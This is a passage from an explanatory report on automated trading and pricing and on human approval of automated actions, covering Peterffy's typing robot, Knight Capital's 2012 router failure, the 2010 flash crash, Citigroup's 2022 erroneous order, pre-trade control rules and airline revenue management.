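Nasdaq had no trading floor, and dealers bought and sold shares by typing orders into a terminal. Kestenbaum's *'We Built A Robot That Types'* describes how Peterffy's engineers wired a terminal directly to their computer in 1987. A Nasdaq official noticed the volume of trades and came to look. The official later called to say the rules required all orders to come through the keyboard, and gave the firm a week to comply. The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers to press the keys. On busy days it typed so fast that it sounded like a machine gun, according to NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down*.

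Whether the machine defeated the rule depends on the rule's purpose. If Nasdaq wanted to stop people tampering with its terminals, the machine was consistent with both the rule's purpose and its wording. If Nasdaq wanted a person to consider each order, the machine prevented that, but so would a clerk who copied orders from a printout without reading them. In the notation of the opening section, compulsory typing increases w, the burden of each decision, but does not raise q, the chance that somebody catches a harmful one.

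Typing did offer one protection, perhaps by accident, because people are slow at it. If faulty software produces one order a second and nobody notices for five minutes, a typist who manages ten orders a minute will have entered 50 bad orders, while an automatic system will have entered 300. A regulator who values that delay would do better to cap the rate of orders than to require typing, because software can enforce a cap and an inspector can check it. Requiring judgement is harder, because the rule would have to state what the person should look for and allow them the time and information to find it. Even then, an inspector could not tell whether the person who pressed the key had thought about the order first.

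Timber Hill met the same kind of obstacle in Germany in 1990. A new electronic exchange there accepted its orders electronically but confirmed trades only on a screen, so the firm built an optical system to read the screen.

### Why the exchanges resisted

In November 2002, Peterffy and Battan (2002) submitted *Why Haven't Dealers and Exchanges More Fully Automated the Handling and Execution of Orders?* to hearings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. They wrote that matching orders is mostly record-keeping, which computers do faster and with fewer mistakes, but that the main share exchanges and four of the five options exchanges still relied on people. They argued that this was because dealers on the floor saw orders before anyone else and could take up to 90 seconds to decide whether to trade with them.

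Those seconds are a kind of option. A dealer might receive an order to buy a share at $20.00 and have a minute to answer. If the price falls to $19.95, the dealer sells at $20.00 and is five cents ahead. If it rises to $20.05, the dealer declines. If the two moves are equally likely, waiting earns an average of 2.5 cents a share at no risk. Peterffy and Battan accepted an estimate of 1 to 2.5 cents for the delay when orders for exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares, were sent between exchanges. They put the figure above three cents for individual shares because their prices move more.

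Automatic execution would remove this income, so asking the exchanges to automate meant asking them "to spend money in order to lose money". Google's operators found approving recommendations a chore, but floor dealers earned their living from the equivalent step. Peterffy says the largest dealers had practical voting control of the exchanges' boards.

Peterffy and Battan blamed the dealers' conduct partly on the way the market was set up. Rules that put customers' orders ahead of professionals' at the same price, and the recent switch from fractions to cents, had made it hard for market makers to profit openly. They feared that removing the hidden income without other changes would drive market makers away. They proposed to drop some of these rules and reward market makers openly, while regulators allowed new electronic exchanges to compete with the old ones.

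The authors had an interest in the outcome because their firm was an electronic market maker and a partner in a new electronic exchange. Later events have supported their view of competition, at least. The first fully electronic American options exchange opened in 2000, and its success prompted the Chicago Board Options Exchange and the Pacific Exchange to introduce automatic execution. Peterffy recalls that Timber Hill had over 200 exchange members on the other American floors to handle 10–15% of national volume, while two people in an office watched its software handle half the volume of the new exchange. That half may have been far fewer trades than the firm handled on the floors, but floor dealers could see that software might replace them.

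### People who can hold back

A more defensible reason to keep human traders was that someone with a few seconds to think can decline to trade when prices look wrong, while an automatic quote is binding until the software withdraws it. Dealers can also use those seconds to profit from waiting, and it is hard to prevent that without also removing the chance to decline a bad trade.

However, caution doesn't explain the Chicago exchange's treatment of the handhelds. Its committee first rejected them as too big. When Peterffy made them smaller, it banned all analytical devices from the trading pits. Peterffy remembers being told they were a "hazard", a concern with some basis, since one of his devices once burst into flames on a trading floor. But a handheld that displayed fair prices left its user just as free to hold back from a trade, and probably quicker to recognise an abnormal price, while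 it threatened competitors who lacked one.

Human traders did not always use their discretion to steady the market. Peterffy told Sosnick about a broker in the 1987 crash who had to buy five put contracts on a $25 share to close a position. The broker offered $25, then $30, then $35, but nobody sold to him until he offered $40. A put can't pay out more than its strike price, so if the strike was about $25, the seller was certain to make at least $15 a share. This is one anecdote from an opponent of floor trading, but it shows that traders may hold back just to get a better price.

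Peterffy also argues that electronic markets coped with the 2008 crash better than trading floors coped with the 1987 one. The comparison is weak because the worst of the 1987 crash came in one day, while the 2008 fall was spread over months. Largely automated markets also plunged within minutes in the crash of May 2010.

Software can also hold back from trading, and other traders can exploit this. *Comments of Thomas Peterffy* (2010), a speech to the world's exchanges, describes traders who suddenly buy everything on offer and then, as "all the machines run for cover", sell it back at a profit. O'Reilly's *Present at the Creation* reports that after that year's crash, Peterffy told Timber Hill to stop making markets in 50 exchange-traded funds, and watched conditions to decide when to widen its prices or trade in smaller amounts. He could do this without approving individual orders. But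 many firms based their own prices on Timber Hill's and were likely to follow it out of the market. When one firm holds back, everyone else can get worse prices, whether a person or a program made the decision.

People also caught an error that the pricing software could not. The Chicago exchange eventually let Timber Hill display its prices on the floor in return for its promise to trade options on the S&P 500 share index for a year. (Institutional Investor dates the deal to 1987 and says it covered handhelds; Peterffy remembers large screens, which Interactive Brokers dates to 1996.) One customer bought 50 contracts, returned the next day for another 50, and kept buying until he had 2,000. Peterffy concluded that something was wrong. The firm had missed that the options expired into a futures contract maturing a month later, which made a difference of about a dollar in the price. He puts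 the loss at $2 million, but 2,000 contracts at the usual $100 per dollar of price would lose only $200,000, so one of the remembered figures must be wrong.

A sale of 50 contracts would not have looked suspicious to anyone reviewing orders one at a time. The repeated sales revealed the error, and a supervisor of the whole system was better placed to notice them. The repetition also made the error expensive. Other traders look for mispriced options, so a pricing mistake attracts far more trades than its share of all prices would suggest.

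### Doubts about speed

In his 2010 speech, Peterffy admitted that he had seen only the good sides of bringing technology to trading and had not foreseen that people would use it "to keep to the letter but avoid the spirit of the rules". That phrase also describes his own machine with rubber fingers.

He still thought automation had made trading much cheaper for everyone, but he came to doubt the race for speed. Saving three milliseconds on an order mostly determines which trader collects a profit, and he told Kestenbaum that it has "absolutely no social value".

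The race can also do harm. When news arrives, an options market maker may have to update hundreds of thousands of quotes, while a fast trader only has to trade against a few that are still out of date. Market makers then widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the losses, or leave the market. Peterffy proposed holding every order for a tenth of a second, except market makers' updates to their own quotes.

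Unlike the delays he had attacked dealers for profiting from, this one would be fixed and public, and nobody could use it to decide whether to honour a quote. It would also have helped his own firm. He was still warning in January 2020 that high-frequency trading could cause rare, extreme market failures, according to Real Vision's *Lessons From a Market Making Kingpin*.

### Who places the orders now

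Some trading floors remain. Since 2021, NYSE Arca Options has led American exchanges in electronic volume for options listed on several exchanges, and it still has a floor in San Francisco, as Markets Media's *NYSE Arca Options Celebrates 50 Years of Trading* reported in 2026. Other firms handle too many trades to process manually. Interactive Brokers, with about 3,180 employees, reported some 4 million trades a day in early 2026, an average of 47 a second around the clock. This volume reflects how far execution is automated, but it doesn't show how many orders software chose, because many of those trades start with a customer's decision to buy.

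The firm's own AI product, Ask IBKR, provides information and doesn't trade. The firm introduced it in 2025 and describes it as a tool for instant answers about a customer's portfolio. But since 2002 the firm has also offered an interface that lets clients' and outside developers' programs connect to its trading system. In principle an AI agent could send orders that way, and whether anyone approved them would depend largely on how the customer had set it up. This is only one broker, so we can't tell from it how common such an arrangement is. If brokers or regulators do require a customer to approve each order, they will face the same difficulty Nasdaq did, because software that can place an order can probably also click "approve".

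## Knight Capital and the 2010 crash: trading too fast for people to stop

By 2012, brokers' software could send orders straight to the American exchanges, without a clerk or machine typing them in. Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software began making trades that nobody had asked for. This went on for 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

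### A fault in the order router

The fault was in SMARS, Knight's order router. When a customer wanted shares, another part of Knight's system passed SMARS a "parent" order, and SMARS sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and one exchange offers 600 and another offers 400, a router can send a child order to each. It has to count the shares bought so far so that it stops at 1,000.

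The fault built up over nine years:

- **2003:** Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- **2005:** Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the code. This meant Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but nobody retested it.
- **July 2012:** Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the old code at the same time.
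- **From 27 July 2012:** Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The exchange's programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

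SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second and 19,000 for each customer order. (In announcing the settlement, the SEC (2013) referred to 4 million orders, but the figure in the settlement itself is for executions, meaning completed trades.) Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

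SMARS failed because it did not register that the customer's order was already full. In the notation of the opening section, the error was in s, the current state. The objective, filling a customer's order, was sensible, and SMARS would have met it if the state had been correct. The error would also have been hard to spot in any single child order, which probably looked like an ordinary trade in a listed share.

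In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

### Why nobody stopped it in time

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when Knight's system sent staff the first of 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Pre-market orders had run into the same installation mistake. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC considered them a missed opportunity to fix the fault before the market opened.

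When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but by the end it held about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times as much. At the average rate of growth, it would have passed the limit in less than a second.

The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Staff would have struggled to find the cause even with a perfect display, because the account mixed positions from several sources.

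Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because the flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is often a good response to a software fault, but only if the older version is safe.

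Knight would have lost far less money if it had disconnected SMARS first and looked for the cause afterwards. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, while disconnecting the router would have cost it some business. Bainbridge had recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached their profit-and-loss limits.

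Knight also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### 6 May 2010: selling without a price limit

Two years before Knight's accident, a program helped cause a crash while working exactly as its user had set it. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* reports the investigation by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*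 (2010) includes an edited version of their summary.

The company used a program that aimed to make up 9% of trading, based on the volume in the previous minute:

contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The program ignored the price and how long the sale should take. It tied its sales to trading volume. A busy market can usually absorb more sales, but volume includes trades by firms that don't intend to keep the contracts. If a few firms passed the same 1,000 contracts among themselves 20 times in a minute, volume would rise by 20,000, and the program would sell 1,800 more contracts in the next minute even if nobody new wanted to own any.

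High-frequency traders, whose software trades rapidly but holds little at any time, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 over the same period. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In the 14 seconds beginning at 2:45:13, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of their value that morning. The price dropped by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

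In an earlier sale, the same company took over five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using manual orders and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. In May 2010, the sale took about 20 minutes. The company, not the software, chose how much human judgement to use. It left a price constraint out of A(s), the set of permitted actions defined in the opening section. This makes the 2010 crash a better example of a badly specified task than Knight's accident.

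The program's share of the blame is disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. These traders and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The paper supports the regulators' account, but the regulators relied partly on an early version of it, so the two are not independent. It also mentions that the data company Nanex argued that none of the seller's orders would trade immediately, while other researchers found that half would.

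The timing also suggests that the program was not the only cause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, as prices rose. The return of buyers therefore mattered at least as much as the pace of selling.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Terrence Duffy (2010) of CME Group, the exchange's owner, told a Senate committee that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts.

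The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. One stop order can push the price far enough to trigger the next. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, the exchange's software paused the E-mini if such a chain would move the price by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning.

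Prices steadied after the pause and soon began to recover. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders supply the orders that led to the rally, and urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. CME had an interest in praising its own mechanism, but regulators also considered the pause effective. Five seconds gives people little time to deliberate, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting trading programs reset and new orders build up. The selling program continued when the market reopened.

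The stock market had circuit breakers that could halt all trading, but the 2010 fall was not large enough to trigger them. Many trading firms' own systems did pause when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether it was safe to resume. They worried that their price data might be wrong, or that the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them with half of a transaction. Some firms went back to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only a few securities.

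Each of these pauses was reasonable for the firm that made it, but together they removed most of the buyers from some stocks. Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", bids as low as a penny that market makers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote. In 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where the stocks had started, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

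While an exchange pauses trading in a stock, nobody can sell it at any price, so such trades can't happen. Within months of the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges were testing a five-minute pause for any covered stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Knight's staff never had a chance to approve or reject the bad orders. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes a different case in its *Final Notice* (2024). On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker had two chances to reject bad orders and approved them both times.

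A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth over $7,000, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader then checked the total, but a data feed had failed and the screen used a price of −1 per unit. It showed a value of −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

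Next, a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of British banks, 65 of them were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of the order. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, which dismissed all the others. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second box, which asked for final confirmation and gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

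The two prompts did not stop the order. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per company, while the size warnings started at $50 million per company or $100 million for the whole basket. A correct order should not have triggered any of them, so their appearance was a sign that something was wrong. But the warning about the total reported only that the system couldn't calculate the value because market data were missing, which may have made the other warnings look like a data problem too.

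The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them. But reading all 711 warnings would have meant going through 40 screens, and a trader forced to do that might well scroll without reading. Like Nasdaq's keyboard rule, forced scrolling adds work without necessarily making the trader think. One clear line stating the total would be better, although the final confirmation did state the total and the trader still approved it.

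We can't judge from one accident how often such prompts work, because when a trader notices an error and clicks "Cancel all", there is no loss and probably no regulator's report. But the case does show that a prompt is a poor last defence against an error this large.

After the second click, an algorithm began to sell the shares in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day. It started with $189 billion of orders, and other automatic controls then suspended $163 billion of them. One of these controls suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

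The team that usually monitored the orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When European markets fell, that desk phoned other trading desks and searched news services for the cause. A separate team, whose monitoring system had filtered out most of the alerts, raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

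The trader found the mistake at 9:07 a.m., 11 minutes after placing the order, on a risk screen that showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The trader had approved $196 billion of orders but recognised the error quickly on the risk screen, perhaps because the trader was using that screen to check a position, not trying to get past it.

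A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion when the accident happened. London added the same limit 11 days later. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never tested how an order passed through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about weak trading controls since 2018.

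Fines make a firm count some of the harm to others that it might otherwise leave out of H, the cost of a harmful action in the handover formula. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than the trading loss, although the fines covered wider failings. Knight's penalty was $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost in the accident.

### Checking orders before they leave

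The main American safeguard, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight had its accident. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and firms had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit
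- orders with an erroneous price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- duplicate orders.

The firm must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

The position of a control matters as much as its content. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but they could not catch a fault inside SMARS itself. The 212 customer orders were valid when they arrived, and the errors appeared only when they left. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A simple version would allow a new child order only if:

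shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new order ≤ shares the customer ordered

For a customer order of 1,000 shares, this check would block every child order after the first 1,000 shares. It doesn't require a forecast or an estimate of the right price. However, it should run in separate software, because the counter in Power Peg once did much the same thing and stopped working when Knight changed the code around it.

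A limit on the firm's total position is cruder but covers more kinds of fault. It would have stopped Knight's orders without anyone having to know what Power Peg was. But a limit set too low will block legitimate trades on a busy day, and one set high enough to avoid this may allow a costly error. Citigroup's London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion per company, which let through $196 billion of mistaken orders because they were spread over 291 companies.

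Firms can still interpret such a rule poorly. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met Rule 15c3-5, but it had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not what the rule required. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note to the law firm's clients, advised other brokers to study the case because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule.

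MiFID II, Europe's main law on financial markets, and the detailed standards in RTS 6 impose similar requirements. Firms need trading limits and controls that prevent incorrect orders, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*. RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel a firm's unexecuted orders.

A kill switch is a weaker protection than a limit because it can't reverse completed trades, and usually somebody has to decide to use it. The damage therefore depends on how long people take:

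unwanted position = trading rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

At its average rate, Knight would have built up a position of about $740 million in five minutes. Citigroup's trader took about three minutes to cancel the order after seeing that something was wrong. Firms still need a kill switch for faults that their limits miss, but it works best if staff know in advance who may use it and don't have to understand the fault first.

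RTS 6 also requires firms to check that an algorithm works with the exchange's systems, simulate how it behaves in stressed markets, and introduce it in a controlled way. A gradual rollout is a useful test only if it includes the kind of order that the new code will handle, so it would not necessarily have saved Knight. The firm installed its new code over several days, but the exchange's programme had not yet started, and the eighth server had no orders for it to handle until 1 August.

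### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they were sent. Many placed these controls on their own servers, so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that they examined closely.

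Most of the weaknesses were in the oversight and testing around these controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and some simulations covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests. At some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge how they traded. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required two of the ten firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will make progress.

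The result is encouraging, but ten firms is a small sample, and the FCA relied on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings. Knight had also concluded in its paperwork that its controls were sufficient. A stronger test would feed deliberately faulty orders through a copy of a firm's whole trading system to see where they stop.

Results across the European Union were more mixed. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' controls in 2024. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes the review as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, evidently the one that coincided with Citigroup's mistaken trade. ESMA announced the outcome in July 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025), most firms had built controls into their trading, but their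 practices often differed and were not always robust.

In February 2026, ESMA followed this with non-binding guidance, its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still counts as algorithmic under the guidance when a person approves or adjusts an order, provided that an algorithm sets any feature of it, such as its price or size. A firm therefore can't escape the rules by adding human approval. Software that only routes orders is exempt from the definition, although a router that also decides how to split them, as SMARS did, would presumably be covered.

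According to Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the guidance also says that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and that compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the trading systems work. Some firms in the FCA's review would find this difficult, since their compliance staff had trouble challenging the algorithms they already had.

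## Airline fares, petrol and online shops: automatic price setting

American Airlines began letting software control who could buy a cheap seat in 1982. Until 1978, US airlines needed a federal agency's permission to change a fare. Deregulation then let in low-cost carriers such as People Express, whose prices American couldn't match on every seat without heavy losses. But INFORMS's *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing* explains that most of American's flights left with empty seats, which cost almost nothing to fill. American therefore decided to sell those seats cheaply while still charging business travellers the full fare.

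American Airlines separated leisure travellers from business travellers by attaching conditions to the cheap fare it introduced in 1977. Customers had to book 30 days ahead and stay over a weekend, which most business travellers could not or would not do. American then had to decide how many cheap seats to sell on each flight.

### Holding seats back

Holidaymakers book early, so an airline has to accept or refuse them before it knows how many business travellers will want the same flight. In 1972, Ken Littlewood of BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, proposed a rule for this. When n seats are left, the airline should

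sell one at the cheap fare if f > F × P(D ≥ n)

Here f is the cheap fare, F is the full fare, and D is the number of customers who will later be willing to pay the full fare. Selling one of the n remaining seats at the cheap fare loses a full-fare sale only if D is at least n.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fares are $150 and $400:

| Seats left (n) | Chance of at least n full-fare customers | Expected revenue from holding the seat | Sell it for $150? |
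|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | $100 | Yes |
| 3 | 45% | $180 | No |
| 2 | 70% | $280 | No |
| 1 | 90% | $360 | No |

The airline sells cheap seats until three are left, and keeps those three for late customers.

American's first version handled two fares. Later systems at other airlines could manage up to 26 fare classes and bookings made a year ahead. McCartney (1997), in *Airlines Rely on Technology To Manipulate Fare Structure*, followed one American flight from Chicago to Phoenix, whose 125 coach seats sold at seven price levels from $238 to $1,404 return. Four weeks before departure, with 69 seats sold, the software began to limit the cheaper levels. A week later it closed the bottom three. Customers in Chicago could no longer buy a cheap ticket, but passengers connecting from New York still could, because their whole journey earned American more. On the day before departure, 130 people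 had booked and the software was offering five more seats at full fare, because it predicted that ten passengers would not show up. The flight left full and nobody had to stay behind.

*Revenue Management*, by McGill and van Ryzin, reports that a large reservations system handled 5,000 transactions a second at peak times, so nobody could have approved each booking individually. The software calculated booking limits in advance, and when a request arrived, the reservations system only looked up whether the fare was still open. An analyst could in principle review the limits beforehand, but the system then accepted or refused each booking automatically.

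*Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) reports that American valued its yield management system at $1.4 billion over three years. That is the airline's own estimate, and Smith's team built the system. INFORMS credits the finished version, called DINAMO, with putting People Express out of business in 1987, but dates that version to 1988. Any damage the software did to People Express must therefore have come mostly from earlier versions.

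### Analysts who adjust the forecast

Software took over seat allocation, but people still chose the fares. In 1997, some airlines' computers suggested responses to competitors' fare changes. McCartney found that a few carriers let the computers make the change, while most required a person to approve it.

People still influence airline pricing. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) draws on two years of data from a large US airline, covering 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes, and on the code of the airline's pricing software. One department draws up a menu of fares. Another forecasts demand and adjusts the forecasts as bookings come in. The software then sets how many seats to sell at each fare.

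The software is simpler than the industry's reputation suggests. It treats each flight separately, so it ignores the chance that a customer who finds one flight too expensive will take the airline's next one. It uses no information about competitors and doesn't account for later revisions to its own decisions.

Analysts who think the resulting prices are too low override the software indirectly, by inflating its demand forecasts. In the example above, if an analyst raises the forecast chance of four full-fare customers from 25% to 40%, the value of holding the fourth seat rises from $100 to $160, and the software holds back four seats instead of three.

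Inflating forecasts is a reasonable way for analysts to work around software that nobody in their department can rewrite. When Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated changes to one department's inputs while keeping the other's the same, the changes they tried brought no financial gain. But the practice makes the software hard to improve. If engineers corrected its faults and the analysts kept inflating their forecasts, prices would probably end up too high. The practice also makes records of overrides misleading, because the analysts adjust the software's inputs, and a firm that counted only changes to its output would find few overrides.

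Better software that charged the most profitable prices would have raised revenue by 14% on the routes where the researchers could compute those prices. Leisure travellers would also have gained, because the existing system's inflated forecasts make early tickets more expensive, but business travellers would have been worse off.

### A fault that customers didn't report

In 1988, American Airlines installed a new version of its software that stopped selling discount tickets too early. The airline's chairman told investment analysts that this had cost as much as $50 million in potential revenue, according to a newspaper report reprinted in RISKS Digest (1988). The fault went unnoticed for 30 to 60 days, whereas Knight's staff saw large unwanted positions soon after the market opened.

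American's mistakes were harder to notice than Knight's, because they were sales that never happened rather than trades that appeared in its accounts. A traveller who heard that the cheap seats had gone presumably booked with another airline. American discovered the fault only when it saw that its discount sales were far out of line with previous quarters. This also makes the loss hard to measure, and the reader who sent the report to the digest warned against trusting the $50 million figure.

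The fault may have been harder to notice because turning away cheap bookings can raise revenue per passenger, the usual measure of success, while reducing total revenue. Suppose a flight carries 60 passengers at $400 and 40 at $150, which brings in $30,000, or $300 each. If the software wrongly turns away 20 of the $150 bookings, revenue falls to $27,000 but revenue per passenger rises to $337.50. American's revenue per passenger rose by 13% that quarter. One investment analyst thought it would have risen by 15% to 17% without the fault, but the fault may instead have contributed to the rise.

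Turning customers away also distorts the data for later forecasts. If 15 people want full-fare seats and the airline has kept only ten, it records ten sales. A forecast based on those records will lead it to keep too few seats again. McGill and van Ryzin describe statistical corrections for this, but these require an estimate of how many customers the airline turned away. Trane's cooling records had a similar gap, because they contained little information about settings the fixed rules never used.

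### Delta and the price for one person

Delta Air Lines is trying to hand more of its analysts' pricing work to software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company. In July 2025, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said the software was pricing about 3% of the domestic network, up from 1% the previous November, according to PhocusWire. Delta hoped to reach 20% by the end of the year. In remarks quoted in One Mile at a Time's *Delta Using AI For Pricing Tickets, To Manipulate Market, Increase Profits*, Hauenstein stressed that this was only a goal and described the work as being in "heavy testing".

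PaxEx.Aero reported that Hauenstein called the system a "super analyst" that works around the clock and uses the same inputs as a human analyst to estimate what prices should be. This description leaves out who approves the prices. The 3% figure doesn't show this either, because it could include both fares the software sets by itself and fares it recommends to an analyst.

The public argument was about setting prices for individual customers. Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025) reported that Delta planned to determine 20% of its prices individually. U.S. Senators Gallego, Warner and Blumenthal then wrote to the airline, warning that fares would rise to each consumer's "pain point" and citing Hauenstein's statement that the technology could predict what people were willing to pay.

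Setting prices by what people will pay can mean estimating this for a group or for each individual. Littlewood's rule needs only an estimate for a group, such as everyone likely to book in the last week. Charging one customer more than another for the same ticket at the same moment requires information about the individual. An airline can fully automate its prices without doing this, and a salesperson can do it without software.

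Delta later denied using personal data to tailor prices, according to The Points Guy. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) complained in a letter that Delta's reply had answered none of the senators' substantive questions. Outsiders could test the denial by asking many people with different browsing and purchase histories to look up the same seat at the same time. If they all saw the same fare, that would be good evidence against individual pricing, although it would not show whether that fare had gone up.

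Delta's competitors have been less firm in their attitudes than they first sounded. American's chief executive said in July 2025 that Delta's approach was not "appropriate" and that American would not do it. Less than two months later, another American executive told investors how AI would help the airline, which has since acknowledged that it is exploring such tools for revenue management. American may still intend to avoid individual prices, since AI can improve a forecast without them. It also still employs people for this work. American Airlines' job advertisement *Analyst/Sr Analyst, Revenue Management Market Analysis* is for analysts to manage fares and seat inventory across parts of its network.

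### Two sellers and a book about flies

Sellers on Amazon's marketplace can automate their prices with much simpler tools. Some set a rule that keeps their price $1 below a rival's, while others use software that looks for the price most likely to win a prominent place on the site (Financial Times, quoted in Hern, 2012, *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*). The $1 rule isn't an optimiser, because it has no objective and makes no predictions, but it still changes prices without anyone's approval.

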